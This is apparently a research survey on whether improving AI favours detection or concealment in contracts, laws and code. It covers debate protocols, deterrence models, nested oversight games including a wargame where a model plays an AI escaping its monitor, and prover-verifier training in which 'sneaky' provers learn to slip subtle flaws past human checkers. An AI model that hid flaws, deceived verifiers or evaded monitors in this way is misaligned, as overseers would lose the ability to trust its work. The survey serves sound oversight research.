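An honest prover with a suitable argument provably comes out ahead on average against any estimator, however much computing power the estimator has. For every dishonest prover, there is also provably an estimator that holds its average score down using comparable effort. The proof guarantees comparable effort only when each claim has few subclaims, because the bound on the estimator's effort includes a factor of eight for every subclaim, which comes to 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also builds its estimator with a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody can run it. Developers would have to rely on training to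 find a good estimator.

In a suitable argument, the prover can answer questions at every level. The argument must also be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cause only small doubts about the conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose 400 out of 600 studies find that a drug works. Overturning 100 of the 400 would remove the majority. If those 100 were chosen at random, each favourable study would have a one-in-four chance of being overturned, and the majority would always disappear, so ρ is 4. For an argument with 600 steps that must all be right, ρ is 600, because overturning one step at random changes each step with probability 1/600 and always changes the conclusion.

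Without stability, a dishonest estimator could spread its error so thinly over the subclaims that an honest prover would gain almost nothing by challenging any of them. Stability also affects how many debates developers must run before they get a useful training signal. That number grows roughly as ρ raised to the power of the number of rounds, so five rounds require on the order of 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if ρ is 10.

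If an honest prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them along with the dishonest ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, and expect stability to hold where many pieces of uncertain evidence support a conclusion, as in empirical science. Stability looks much less likely for the claim that a contract contains no harmful clause, since one bad clause in 500 makes that claim false. An honest supplier could therefore lose the debate, much as honest banks lose money in the model of rigged loans. The supplier could improve its chances by making the contract less fragile, for instance with a clause that keeps the four-hour repair duty in force regardless of the definitions.

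The guarantees also hold only on average. They are meant to ensure that training rewards honesty, but the judge may still get individual questions wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what to do about systematic mistakes by human judges and about debaters who hide information in the subclaims themselves. The theory is also still changing, and a July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

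*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, 2026) gives a better protocol for the same class of problems, in which honesty is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. The earlier guarantee assumed that the prover chooses a strategy first and the estimator adapts to it. Li also proves that no protocol for this class can do better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using only the judge's answers to questions. Further progress on fragile arguments may therefore require changing the arguments or knowing more about how the judge reasons.

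*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that any investigation of scalable oversight should centre on learning, whereas earlier theory mostly represents the AI system as a machine with more computing power than its judge. Barnes and Christiano had drawn a related distinction between knowledge from step-by-step reasoning, which debate can examine, and knowledge from generalising from data. An auditor trained on thousands of supply contracts might rightly distrust a contract without being able to point to a clause, and a drafter trained on the same data might have learned which wording reviewers tend to accept.

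## The case that the rules of the contest matter more than capability

If the hospital and its supplier both buy a better AI model, the supplier can write a more intricate contract and the hospital can check it more thoroughly. A bad definition may then be as likely to go unnoticed as before, even though both sides are spending more. On this third view, the outcome depends mainly on who loses when the wording is unclear and what happens to a drafter who gets caught.

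### More work for the same result

*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) makes this argument about American law. The essay appeared in "AI as Normal Technology", a newsletter about the institutional bottlenecks between what AI can do and its effect on the world. The essay distinguishes the outputs of legal work, such as contracts and motions, from the outcomes clients want, such as a settled dispute. Many outcomes depend on whether one side's lawyers are better than the other's, so extra output on both sides can cancel out.

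Curl and colleagues draw on the shift to electronic documents, which made searching cheaper but also left far more to search. During discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents, one party can demand too much and the other can bury the useful pages among useless ones. An association of defence lawyers estimated that parties hand over more than 1,000 pages for every page they show at trial. Large companies' average spending on major lawsuits rose from $66 million a year in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues admit that the evidence is too thin to say whether digitisation caused the increase.

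Contracts have grown longer too. Merger agreements went from 35 pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016, though one legal scholar argues that the extra pages deal with real new risks. Negotiating a contract is also less of a fight than a lawsuit, since the hospital and the supplier both gain if the ventilators work. But even if AI could draft fifty perfect clauses instantly, the hospital's staff would still need time to understand them.

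Chang (2026), in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, reaches a similar conclusion by analogy with coal. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption because they made coal worth using for more purposes. Chang thinks cheaper legal work will likewise attract new clients and lead everyone to expect greater thoroughness.

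The analogy supports growth in legal work better than growth in total cost. Total cost rises only if new demand outweighs the saving, and a review of energy use that Chang cites found that new demand typically cancels 20 to 40% of the saving, before effects on the wider economy. At that rate, a tool that could cut the hospital's review costs by $50,000 would still save at least $30,000. Chang's other example is less encouraging, because new urban motorways attract almost enough traffic to fill them. The same could happen in contract review if the supplier responds to the hospital's lower reading costs by writing more.

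Federal courts in the United States already have more to read. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that, excluding cases filed by prisoners, the share of civil cases brought or defended by people without lawyers was about 11% for many years and rose to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. By mid-2025, the filings, orders and other entries that such cases generated in their first 180 days were 158% above the average before AI tools became common, but the cases didn't end any sooner.

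*The New Pro Se* (2026) used features of style, such as unusually even sentence lengths, to flag complaints that people had probably written with AI. Among complaints that didn't use a standard form, the flagged ones had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 for the rest. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others, and the flagged complaints' win rate was no better.

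Curl and colleagues would predict more writing without better results, but these figures only weakly support their explanation. First-time filers wrote more of the flagged complaints and might have done worse anyway, and many recent cases are unfinished. Neither study shows what happens when both sides use AI. The figures are better evidence of who pays. A person can now write a complaint almost for free, but a judge and a defendant must still deal with it. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) describes these plaintiffs as a costly new opponent for large law firms. One firm counted 49% more employment suits by people without lawyers in a single year. Similarly, a supplier could add twenty pages to a contract for almost nothing, and the hospital would have to pay to have them read.

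### How good an auditor has to be to deter

An auditor that misses most flaws can still be good enough if drafters fear the penalty. The usual way to calculate this descends from a 1972 paper by the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo, who treated tax evasion as a gamble. Suppose the supplier gains *g* from its definition if nobody detects it and loses *F* if somebody does. If the probability of detection is *p*, the supplier's average gain is

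(1 − *p*)*g* − *pF*.

This is negative, so concealment doesn't pay, when

*p* > *g* / (*g* + *F*).

If the definition is worth $100,000 to the supplier and the penalty is $300,000, the chance of detection, *p*, must exceed 25% to deter the supplier. An auditor that missed seven such definitions in ten would still deter it. With a penalty of $900,000, the threshold falls to 10%. But capability still matters, because a better drafter can lower *p*. If AI helped the supplier reduce *p* to 1%, the penalty would have to be 99 times the gain.

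Sandmo, in *An Evasive Topic*, a later review of this research, gives the equivalent condition for tax. If evaders who get caught pay twice the normal tax rate on the income they hid, hiding some income is worthwhile whenever the chance of detection is below one half. Tax authorities audit far fewer than 10% of taxpayers, so the model seems to predict that nearly everyone evades, which critics find unrealistic. Sandmo suggests that people may overestimate their chance of being caught, or may refrain out of conscience or fear of disgrace. Another reason is that in most Western countries employers report wages directly to the tax authority, so an employee who understates them is almost certain to be caught. This is strong evidence that rules matter, since a reporting requirement can raise the chance of detection to nearly 100% without making auditors any better at reading tax returns.

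The 25% threshold depends on several assumptions about the drafter and the courts, including that the supplier cares only about its average gain. A supplier that especially dislikes large losses would give up at a lower chance of detection. One that would go bankrupt after paying $100,000 has only that much to lose, so its threshold is 50%.

Sandmo also points out that the basic model treats discovery as the same as conviction. Suppose the hospital finds the definition but decides half the time that a lawsuit isn't worth the trouble, and in those cases the supplier keeps its gain. The auditor then has to catch 50% of such definitions to deter the supplier as well as before.

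False alarms weaken deterrence because they make honesty less rewarding. If an honest supplier has a probability *f* of paying the penalty by mistake, the threshold becomes

(*g* + *fF*) / (*g* + *F*).

With *f* at 10%, it rises from 25% to 32.5%. A person who checks each alarm before anyone pays can lower *f*, but that takes time.

Actual penalties are often much smaller than three times the gain. John Hand, for instance, lost only what his altered release would have gained him, so he ended up roughly where he would have been if he had signed honestly. If caught drafters can expect nothing worse, *F* is close to zero and, apart from legal costs and damage to the drafter's reputation, concealment is worth trying even against an excellent auditor.

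### Reading unclear words against their writer

A court can make unclear wording useless to its drafter instead of fining them. Under a rule called *contra proferentem*, courts read an ambiguous contract term against the party that proposed it. Kryla-Cudna (2025) traces the rule to Roman law and reports that most modern legal systems recognise some form of it. The University of Waterloo's *Contra proferentem* gives the British judge Lord Mustill's reasoning that people who propose wording have presumably looked after their own interests, so if it is doubtful whether they were meant to get a benefit, they probably weren't.

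If the hospital's contract had left "critical fault" undefined, this rule would have helped by making the supplier either state its narrow meaning openly or risk losing it in court. But the definition on page 71 is clear, so a court has no ambiguity to resolve. The rule therefore does little against a drafter who hides a clear term where few people will look. It can also be hard to tell who proposed a term that both sides edited. Some parties avoid the rule by declaring in the contract that they both wrote every word, and Delaware's Court of Chancery has enforced such declarations.

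Even where the rule applies, it may not produce clearer writing. *Contra Proferentem* (Boardman, 2006) describes insurers that kept wording for decades although courts repeatedly called it ambiguous and ruled against them. Each ruling made the meaning more predictable, and insurers often value predictability more than getting their preferred meaning. A customer would have to read the court decisions to learn what the policy means.

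Some courts give insurance customers more protection by enforcing what a customer could reasonably have expected, whatever the policy says. One state supreme court disregarded clear wording because nobody had proved that the customer knew about it. A hospital with the same protection could get the definition on page 71 set aside, though courts would probably be less generous to a buyer with its own lawyers. Boardman warns that such rulings also weaken insurers' incentive to write clearly, because an insurer with a clear policy can still lose.

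### Looking past the wording

Under the *economic substance doctrine*, American courts can disallow tax benefits from a transaction even if it follows the text of the tax law exactly. Where the doctrine applies, the transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial reason for it other than reducing that tax.

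In *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026), the Tenth Circuit applied the doctrine to a telecommunications company that had found a mismatch in a 2017 tax law and claimed a $2.4 billion deduction. For purposes of the appeal, the government didn't dispute that the company had followed the wording of the tax code. The company had admitted that the key steps failed both tests, but argued that the doctrine couldn't override the code's literal terms. Two of the three judges disagreed, and the company lost the deduction.

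The case shows how such a rule can succeed where a patch fails. The Treasury issued a regulation in 2019 to close this particular gap, but a lower court struck it down because the Treasury hadn't given the public notice and a chance to comment. The doctrine worked even though nobody had foreseen the mismatch when Congress wrote the doctrine into the tax code in 2010. The majority also judged the series of steps as a whole, partly because taxpayers could otherwise protect any scheme by including some ordinary transactions in it.

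This flexibility makes the law less predictable. The dissenting judge pointed out that the statute applies only to transactions for which the doctrine is "relevant", and accused the majority of handing the government "a blank check" to attack any transaction it dislikes. The lower court in the Liberty Global case saw no need to decide relevance separately from the two tests, whereas the Tax Court requires a separate decision, according to the National Law Review. An honest company might avoid a legitimate transaction because it can't tell how a court will treat it.

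The penalty for failing the tests is 40% of the unpaid tax, on top of the tax itself. In the deterrence calculation, a taxpayer who hopes to save $100 risks losing $40, so the threshold is 100/140, or about 71%. A mediocre auditor would fall far short of that, especially as the government must also win in court. Taxpayers have a reason to disclose the transaction when they file their return, because doing so lowers the penalty.

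### When silence is bad news

Under the right conditions, sellers will disclose their own flaws even if no auditor looks for them. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Suppose five suppliers offer contracts whose hidden terms would cost the hospital $0, $10,000, $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000. Each supplier knows its own figure and can easily prove it. If they all stay silent, the hospital expects an average hidden cost of $20,000 and lowers its offers by that amount.

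The two best suppliers can get a better price by proving their figures. The remaining three then average $30,000, so the $20,000 supplier gains by proving its figure too. The last two average $35,000, so the $30,000 supplier does the same. Only the worst supplier has nothing to gain from disclosure, so the hospital can infer that the silent supplier is the worst one.

A supplier can easily show the hospital a particular clause in a contract, but it is much harder to prove that no combination of clauses does any harm. Programmers can sometimes give a machine-checked proof that their code has a stated property, but no such proof can cover everything a hospital might object to. If the supplier copied the definition from an old template, it may not know about the flaw, so its silence means little. The hospital must also notice what is missing, and the supplier can say that it disclosed the definition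 because the words are on page 71.

The hospital could deal with this last problem by asking for a one-page list of every term that narrows a promised duty, and making any such term left off the list unenforceable. The supplier would then have to list the definition, where the manager would see it before signing, or lose the right to rely on it. The two sides might still argue about what counts as narrowing a duty, and a supplier with no competitors could refuse.

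Legislation is harder, because a statute has no single drafter who can carry the burden. Staff, lobbyists and committees may all have shaped a section, and hundreds of legislators vote on it, some without knowing it is there. If nobody knows who wrote the section, a court can't read the wording against its drafter or infer anything from the drafter's silence. The economic substance doctrine partly avoids this problem because whoever uses the loophole bears the cost. But the doctrine needs a transaction to disallow, so it would not have helped against the section barring states from regulating AI, which would have taken effect without one.

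### Where the three views part

People disagree about whether the same improvement in AI helps detection or concealment more. If penalties work, the answer matters mostly when the improvement moves the chance of detection across the threshold at which hiding something stops being worthwhile. If that threshold is 25%, raising an auditor's recall from 30% to 90% won't change whether a calculating supplier tries to hide something. The auditor will still catch many more honest mistakes, which suppliers make without weighing the penalty.

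Speed matters most to the case for concealment, which relies on drafters finding loopholes faster than legislatures close them. A general rule can cover loopholes that nobody has found yet, but courts still have to apply it, which can take years. The Liberty Global transactions took place in December 2018, and the appeal over them ended more than seven years later.

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the hospital only rereads a page, a false alarm takes a few minutes of a lawyer's time, and an auditor that raises many alarms may be worth having. If the drafter is penalized, the same error rate means that honest drafters are punished and have less reason to stay honest.

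The views also differ on whether anyone can make the drafter responsible for disclosing harmful terms. If the supplier must list its harmful terms or lose them, the hospital no longer has to search every combination of clauses, and hiding something in a long document loses much of its advantage. If the supplier can't be made to do this, the result again depends on how well the auditor searches. Shifting the burden to the drafter works best when the drafter is identifiable and has something to lose, and an AI system may not have anything to lose.

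## Measured contests: what happens as AI models on both sides improve

When attackers and defenders both get better tools, the attackers may gain at first and the defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, derive this pattern from a simple model of software flaws. A program contains *N* flaws that nobody has found yet. An attacker looks for flaws to exploit and a defender looks for flaws to patch. If the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random and independently of the other, the attacker is left on average with

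*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

flaws that still work. Take a program with 100 flaws, and let both sides always find the same number. If each finds 10, the attacker keeps 9, because the two searches rarely overlap. If each finds 50, the attacker keeps 25. If each finds 90, the attacker is back to 9, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has nothing.

The defender wins in the end because a thorough enough search finds every flaw, and a patched flaw is useless to the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship can achieve anything like this complete coverage against missiles. If the ship fires one interceptor at each missile and each interceptor hits 80% of the time, two missiles in 10 get through, and 20 in 100. To stop them all, the ship would have to fill every path with interceptors, which would get in one another's way. Adding weapons on both sides therefore keeps helping the attacker.

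Loopholes in an existing law resemble the software flaws, since the text is fixed and both sides can search it. However, a legislature may take years to close the ones it finds. Planted flaws are more like missiles, because the drafter can always add another. The model therefore supports the case for detection mainly where the number of flaws is limited and the auditor can find nearly all of them.

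Garfinkel and Dafoe add that the defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, as they might if they used similar tools. That helps a government racing tax advisers to find old loopholes, but not the hospital, whose supplier already knows where the bad definition is.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the later improvement also depends on the defender spending money. In the example with 100 flaws, an attacker who finds 50 keeps 25 if the defender also finds 50, but 45 if the defender still finds only 10. A small hospital that buys no auditing tools could stay in the second position however good the tools become. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats how to steer this balance towards safety as an open question.

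### Rating every model in both roles

Theory alone doesn't show whether today's documents are before or after the turning point. Experiments can help only if they improve both sides, and *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) observes that little research on how well AI models resist attack has explicitly studied the balance between attack and defense. Engels and colleagues studied this kind of balance in early 2025 with up to 14 language models per game. Each model played both auditor and drafter and received a separate rating for each role.

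The difference between two players' *Elo ratings* predicts how often each will win. If the auditor's rating is *G* and the drafter's is *H*, the auditor's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

When an auditor and a drafter have equal ratings, each has a 50% chance of winning. An auditor rated 200 points higher than the drafter wins 76% of the time, and one rated 400 points higher wins 91% of the time, or ten games for each one it loses. Engels and colleagues had every auditor play every drafter, then chose the ratings that best matched the results.

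Engels and colleagues measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. They call the measure imperfect, and these votes partly reflect style.

A model's skill in a role was expected to follow three straight lines as its general ability rises. Below some minimum ability, the model can't play the game, so small improvements make no difference. Above that minimum, each extra point of general ability adds a fixed number of points to its rating in the role. The line goes flat again once the model plays as well as anyone can. Ratings in a game of counting to 21 roughly followed this pattern. The models wrote programs to play it, and their ratings stopped rising once they had found the winning strategy.

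The slope of the middle line shows how much a role gains from general ability. In a hypothetical case, the auditor starts 200 points ahead and gains 0.5 points for each point of general ability, while the drafter gains a full point. The auditor's lead then shrinks if both models' general ability rises by the same amount.

| Improvement in both sides' general ability | Auditor's lead | Auditor's win rate |
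|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 0 | 50% |
| 800 | −200 | 24% |

This trend can reverse if the drafter's line flattens first. If the drafter stops improving after the first 400 points but the auditor keeps improving, the auditor's lead is back at 200 after 800 points, and it wins 76% of games again. A forecast therefore needs each role's slope and the point at which that role stops improving, and nobody knows that point for most real tasks.

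### Four games with different results

In the party game *Mafia*, five villagers try to identify a sixth player who is secretly eliminating them. The villagers correspond to the auditors. As models' general ability rose, they improved at both roles, but more as villagers, which supports the case for detection.

In the debate game, two models argued for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a third model judged them. More able judges chose the right answer more often, but more able debaters earned about the same ratings as less able ones. Engels and colleagues had expected the debaters' ratings to stay flat because the debaters work against each other. The results also favour detection, although better judges did hardly any better on one of the four sets of questions, and each set had only 20 questions.

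The wargame was a story about a fictional AI company. One model played an AI trying to escape, another played its monitor, and a third narrated the events and decided who had won. Better monitors won more often, but better escapers didn't, possibly because the escapers all used similar strategies. It is hard to know how much the result depends on the narrator, which often reused the same ideas. For example, a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma appeared in 12% of the transcripts as the person the AI was trying to manipulate.

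The game closest to document review used 225 programming problems with known solutions. The drafter altered each solution so that it still passed the original tests but gave a wrong answer for at least one input. The auditor then read the program five times, and the majority verdict decided whether it had caught the drafter. Drafters gained much more from general ability than auditors did, the opposite of the previous result.

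### More flaws that work, but no better hidden

The code game appears to support the case that concealment gains more, but being caught by the auditor was only one way for a drafter to lose. A drafter also lost if it failed to produce a working flaw, either because the altered program failed its tests or because the wrong answer never appeared. Each drafter had up to five attempts, and weaker models often failed them all.

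Engels and colleagues found that stronger drafters succeeded more often because they were better at programming, not at hiding flaws. Stronger models produced more flaws that worked, but their working flaws were no more likely to get past the auditor than those of weaker models.

An example with invented figures shows how misleading the combined rating can be. A weak drafter produces a working flaw 20% of the time and a strong one 80% of the time, and auditors miss half of the working flaws in both cases. The weak drafter therefore wins 10% of games and the strong one 40%. Against the same auditors, the strong drafter rates about 310 Elo points higher, although its flaws are just as easy to find. Even a drafter whose flaws always worked would win only 50% of games, a further gain of about 70 points, which is much less than a line through the first two results would predict.

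The main result is therefore weak evidence about concealment itself. It still matters to the people who receive documents, because auditors will have more flaws to catch if more drafters can make a flaw work. But drafters can improve little more in this way once nearly every attempt succeeds, and models have become much better at programming since early 2025.

The game also has limits that could hide gains on either side. The auditors saw only altered programs, so one that flagged everything would have had a perfect score. If more capable auditors raised fewer false alarms, their scores did not reflect it. The flaws were often obvious to people, and each program was much simpler than real software, where an attack may involve several files.

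### Overseeing a stronger model in steps

*Nested oversight* is a proposal for overseeing a new system that is more capable than the trusted auditor. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next, and so on up to the new system. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

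To see when this helps, imagine a game in which both roles gain one point for each point of general ability, and the auditor leads by 400 points when the two models are equally able. The trusted model has to oversee one that is 800 points more able. In a single step it is 400 points behind and succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps of 400, each contest is even, so both succeed 25% of the time. With four steps of 200, the auditor leads by 200 each time, and the chance that all four succeed is

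0.76⁴ ≈ 0.33.

With eight steps, the chance of success falls to 27%, because the chain can fail at more points. If a drafter and an auditor of equal ability were evenly matched, a single step would succeed only 1% of the time, and splitting it in two would lower the chance slightly. Nested oversight can help only if the auditor already has an advantage.

Engels and colleagues worked out the best number of steps for each of their games and estimated the chance of overseeing a model with a general rating 400 points higher than the first auditor's.

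| Game | Role that gained more from general ability | Estimated success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Auditor | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Auditor | 13.5% |
| Planted flaws in code | Drafter | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Auditor | 9.4% |

The debate figure is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. In the other games, a player acting at random would almost never win. The wargame has the lowest figure even though its auditors gained more from increases in general ability than its escapers did. The auditors must therefore have started far behind, and their larger gains are little help if they have to win now.

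On balance these estimates favour the case for concealment when the drafter is much more able than the auditor, but they are rough. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so a gap of 400 is wider than any that Engels and colleagues tested. They assumed that the straight lines do not flatten beyond the data. They also tested only single steps and calculated the results for chains from those. In a real chain, a flaw that one model misses might make the next model less trustworthy too, and multiplying the separate chances would not capture this.

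### Training a prover and a verifier together

Engels and colleagues prompted their models to deceive, because the companies that own many of the models don't let outsiders retrain them. None of the drafters had practised against an auditor and learned from their own failures. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave both sides practice in an earlier experiment at OpenAI, reported in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a large model to write solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and a much smaller one to check them.

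When told to be "helpful", the large model (the *prover*) earned a reward for correct solutions that the small *verifier* rated as convincing. When told to be "sneaky", it earned the reward for wrong ones instead. In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture of correct and wrong solutions, then trained the prover against that verifier and added its solutions to the mixture for the next round. All the problems had known answers, so the researchers could always tell which solutions were wrong.

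Training the prover and verifier together was meant to make solutions easier to check. Training a prover only to get the right answer had made it accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its writing eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as that training went on. When the prover and verifier were trained together, people got better and faster at judging the helpful solutions over successive rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's and were correct much more often.

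Early sneaky solutions contained several obvious mistakes, but later ones tended to have one small flaw in otherwise sound reasoning, and people became worse at spotting them. The evidence that people became worse is weaker than the result for helpful solutions, because it comes from a pilot study whose design Kirchner and colleagues describe as flawed.

Even so, it is a reason to be careful with the finding that stronger drafters were no better at hiding their flaws. Those drafters were more capable in general but had not practiced getting past an auditor. Kirchner's sneaky provers did have practice, and they apparently learned to hide mistakes from people they had never been trained to fool. A supplier that keeps testing its drafts against an auditing model might learn the same skill without becoming more capable in general.

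The verifiers also became harder to fool over successive rounds, with provers needing more and more training to find convincing wrong solutions. Larger verifiers became hard to fool sooner. After the first round, none of the researchers' attacks fooled a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power within a fixed amount of training. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable until the fifth round.

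But making the verifier as large as the prover didn't help. The verifier stopped getting harder to fool with each round, and the prover's solutions became hard for people to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power also did badly, perhaps because it was too weak to check the work.

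This experiment gives some support to all three views. The auditor improved with practice, and the deceiver seems to have improved too. But the clearest result for human checkers came from changing what the honest writer was rewarded for, which fits the view that the rules of the contest matter more than capability. In the contract example, the hospital would do better if its supplier lost money whenever the hospital's auditor couldn't follow a clause. However, the training needed known answers, which don't exist for most contracts.

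### The cost of being easy to check

Writing for a checker made Kirchner's prover less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for a model trained only to be correct, and calls this loss the "legibility tax". The loss matters for oversight because developers have a reason to skip a safety measure that makes their product worse.

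Kim and Lee avoided nearly all of the loss in accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One learned only to solve the problems, and the other learned to turn each solution into a form that a small verifier could check. The solutions were right 57.0% of the time before translation and 56.9% after. A single model trained in much the same way as Kirchner's was right 22.3% of the time. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested such a translator as future work.

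The follow-up used small models that were already old by 2026, and it didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. The translator has to reach the solver's answer but can use different reasoning, so a reader would be checking an argument for the answer, not a record of how the solver got there. That is enough for an arithmetic problem, but for a contract it would be like giving the hospital a plain summary, which protects the hospital only if it binds the supplier.

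Training of this kind also doesn't guarantee protection against a determined deceiver. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that hold against every strategy a prover might use from results about average error over a set of tasks. Kirchner's verifiers became harder to fool with the attacks the researchers tried, but they say these were far from a complete test.

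### Newer models and other kinds of contest

No one appears to have published a repeat of the four games or of the original prover-verifier experiment with the strongest models of 2026. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) surveys related research and finds that some risks rise as models grow while others fall, and that most comparisons involve only two to five model sizes.

Canale also reanalysed data on small language models that classify text and that researchers had trained to resist attacks. The computation needed to keep attacks below a 10% success rate grew as the model's size to the power 0.60. A model ten times larger therefore needed about four times as much, so larger models needed less computation relative to their size. But the survey reports that attackers gain more from extra computation than defenders gain from this sort of training. These findings can both be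 true if the defender has enough computation to resist a given attack but falls behind when the attacker also uses more.

In another result from the survey, oversight improved as the supervised model grew, but only where the auditor was already good. When researchers trained models under the supervision of a lie detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of deception that went undetected fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for one about 400 times larger. The trend was reliable only for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies.

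How people use an auditor can matter as much as which model they choose. Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026), in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, asked 2026 models to judge long pieces of work against lists of requirements. For the legal work, the judge was also given the full contract. The judges agreed less with human experts as the number of requirements per reading grew. Giving a judge more computation for one long reading generally didn't solve the problem, but dividing the list among several readings did. A weaker judge with a divided list could match or beat a stronger judge that checked the whole list at once.

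The same study tested producers that had a reason to make their work look better than it was. Overloaded judges, including the strongest model tested, accepted many more unmet requirements when the producer could choose how to present the work. Dividing the list of requirements removed most of this advantage where overload had caused it. It did not stop a producer that could persuade the judge on each requirement separately, but having another model argue the opposite side helped in that case. These results support the third view, because changing the arrangement changed who won even though the models' abilities stayed the same.

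*LLM Wardens* supports the same conclusion for conversations. Its private adviser, a model with no special training, significantly reduced how often a persuasive adversary succeeded. For the hospital, dividing its checklist or adding an independent adviser may be a cheaper improvement than buying a more capable auditor, and neither requires the supplier's agreement.

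## How well AI auditors find flaws in laws and contracts

Dividing up a checklist helps only if the auditor recognises a problem when it looks in the right place. Sadler and Sherburn tested this on the real statutes in which their volunteer lawyers had planted flaws. The best of six AI models from spring 2025 found the flaw one time in ten.

### Statutes that no longer work

The puzzles imitate what Sadler and Sherburn call a *legal zero-day*. In software security, a zero-day is a flaw that the developer doesn't know about and so has had no time to fix. A legal zero-day is an unnoticed flaw in the law that causes serious disruption as soon as somebody points it out, without any court case, and takes weeks or months to repair. One came to light in Australia in 2017, although nobody had changed the law. The constitution had barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901, but nobody had realised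 how this rule interacted with other countries' citizenship laws. The deputy prime minister had to resign, and the disruption lasted about 18 months.

*Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes nine puzzles based on laws from Australia, Britain, India and Brazil, on subjects including food safety, data privacy and copyright. The models received both the original legislation and the altered act. They were told to review the altered act for the office that drafts Australia's bills, ignore typing errors, and explain why any problem they found would matter. A model that could see which words had changed would therefore still have had to work out how the change affected the rest of the act.

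Another AI model compared each answer with the lawyer's own explanation of the flaw. The percentages Sadler and Sherburn published imply these counts:

| Model | Right answers | Score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 of 90 | 10.0% | ±13.5 |
| o3 | 6 of 90 | 6.7% | ±9.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 of 270 | 5.2% | ±5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9 of 270 | 3.3% | ±3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 90 | 2.2% | ±3.4 |
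| o4-mini | 5 of 270 | 1.9% | ±2.8 |

The margin of error on the best score is larger than the score because there were only nine puzzles. A model that always solved one puzzle and never solved the others would score 11%, and the standard formula would give it a margin of about 22 points. Running each puzzle ten or thirty times shows how a model does on that puzzle, but not how it would do on a new one. Sadler and Sherburn say their test distinguishes between models, but every interval in the table overlaps with all the others, so the ranking means little.

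The grading is less of a worry, but still open to some doubt. The AI judge agreed with lawyers on all 25 answers that they also marked. But that sample would have contained only about one right answer if right answers were as rare there as in the whole test. The judge, o3, was also one of the six models under test.

The test was easier than real work partly because the lawyers had cut long statutes down to the sections needed to find the flaw, which left the models much less to search. It was harder in that each puzzle had only one accepted answer, so a model that reported a different but genuine problem in the act got no credit. Sadler and Sherburn acknowledge that real legal systems may contain a very large number of such flaws. They expected human experts to do much better than the models, but they give no scores for lawyers on the puzzles.

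The low scores come from models that are now well over a year old. Sadler and Sherburn published a version of the study in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2026, but according to Diakopoulos, it still covered six models, none of which scored above 10%. No one appears to have published results for newer models. Diakopoulos expects any model to do much better with access to online legal commentary. Sadler and Sherburn kept the models offline so that they couldn't look up the laws, but suggest that a future test could allow internet access if lawyers wrote a whole new bill for it. Internet access would carry a risk, because lawyers could publish material meant to influence an opponent's AI system, a tactic Charlotin (2026) describes in *AI & Law Stuff*.

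### Alarms on nearly every contract

More data is available on contracts. For their CLAUSE benchmark, Roy Choudhury and colleagues altered contracts in ten ways. They used five basic types of alteration: vague wording, missing terms, inconsistent terminology, broken structure and outright contradiction. Each type had two versions, one that made the contract inconsistent with itself and one that made it conflict with the law.

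These flaws were probably easier to notice than ones a deceptive drafter would write. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, generated them, and a Gemini model then threw out any it didn't consider strong and meaningful contradictions. A deceptive drafter would instead keep the alterations that a reviewer was likely to accept. Three specialists in language technology checked a quarter of the results and approved 98.6% of them, but only one legal expert took part, to confirm that the categories were realistic.

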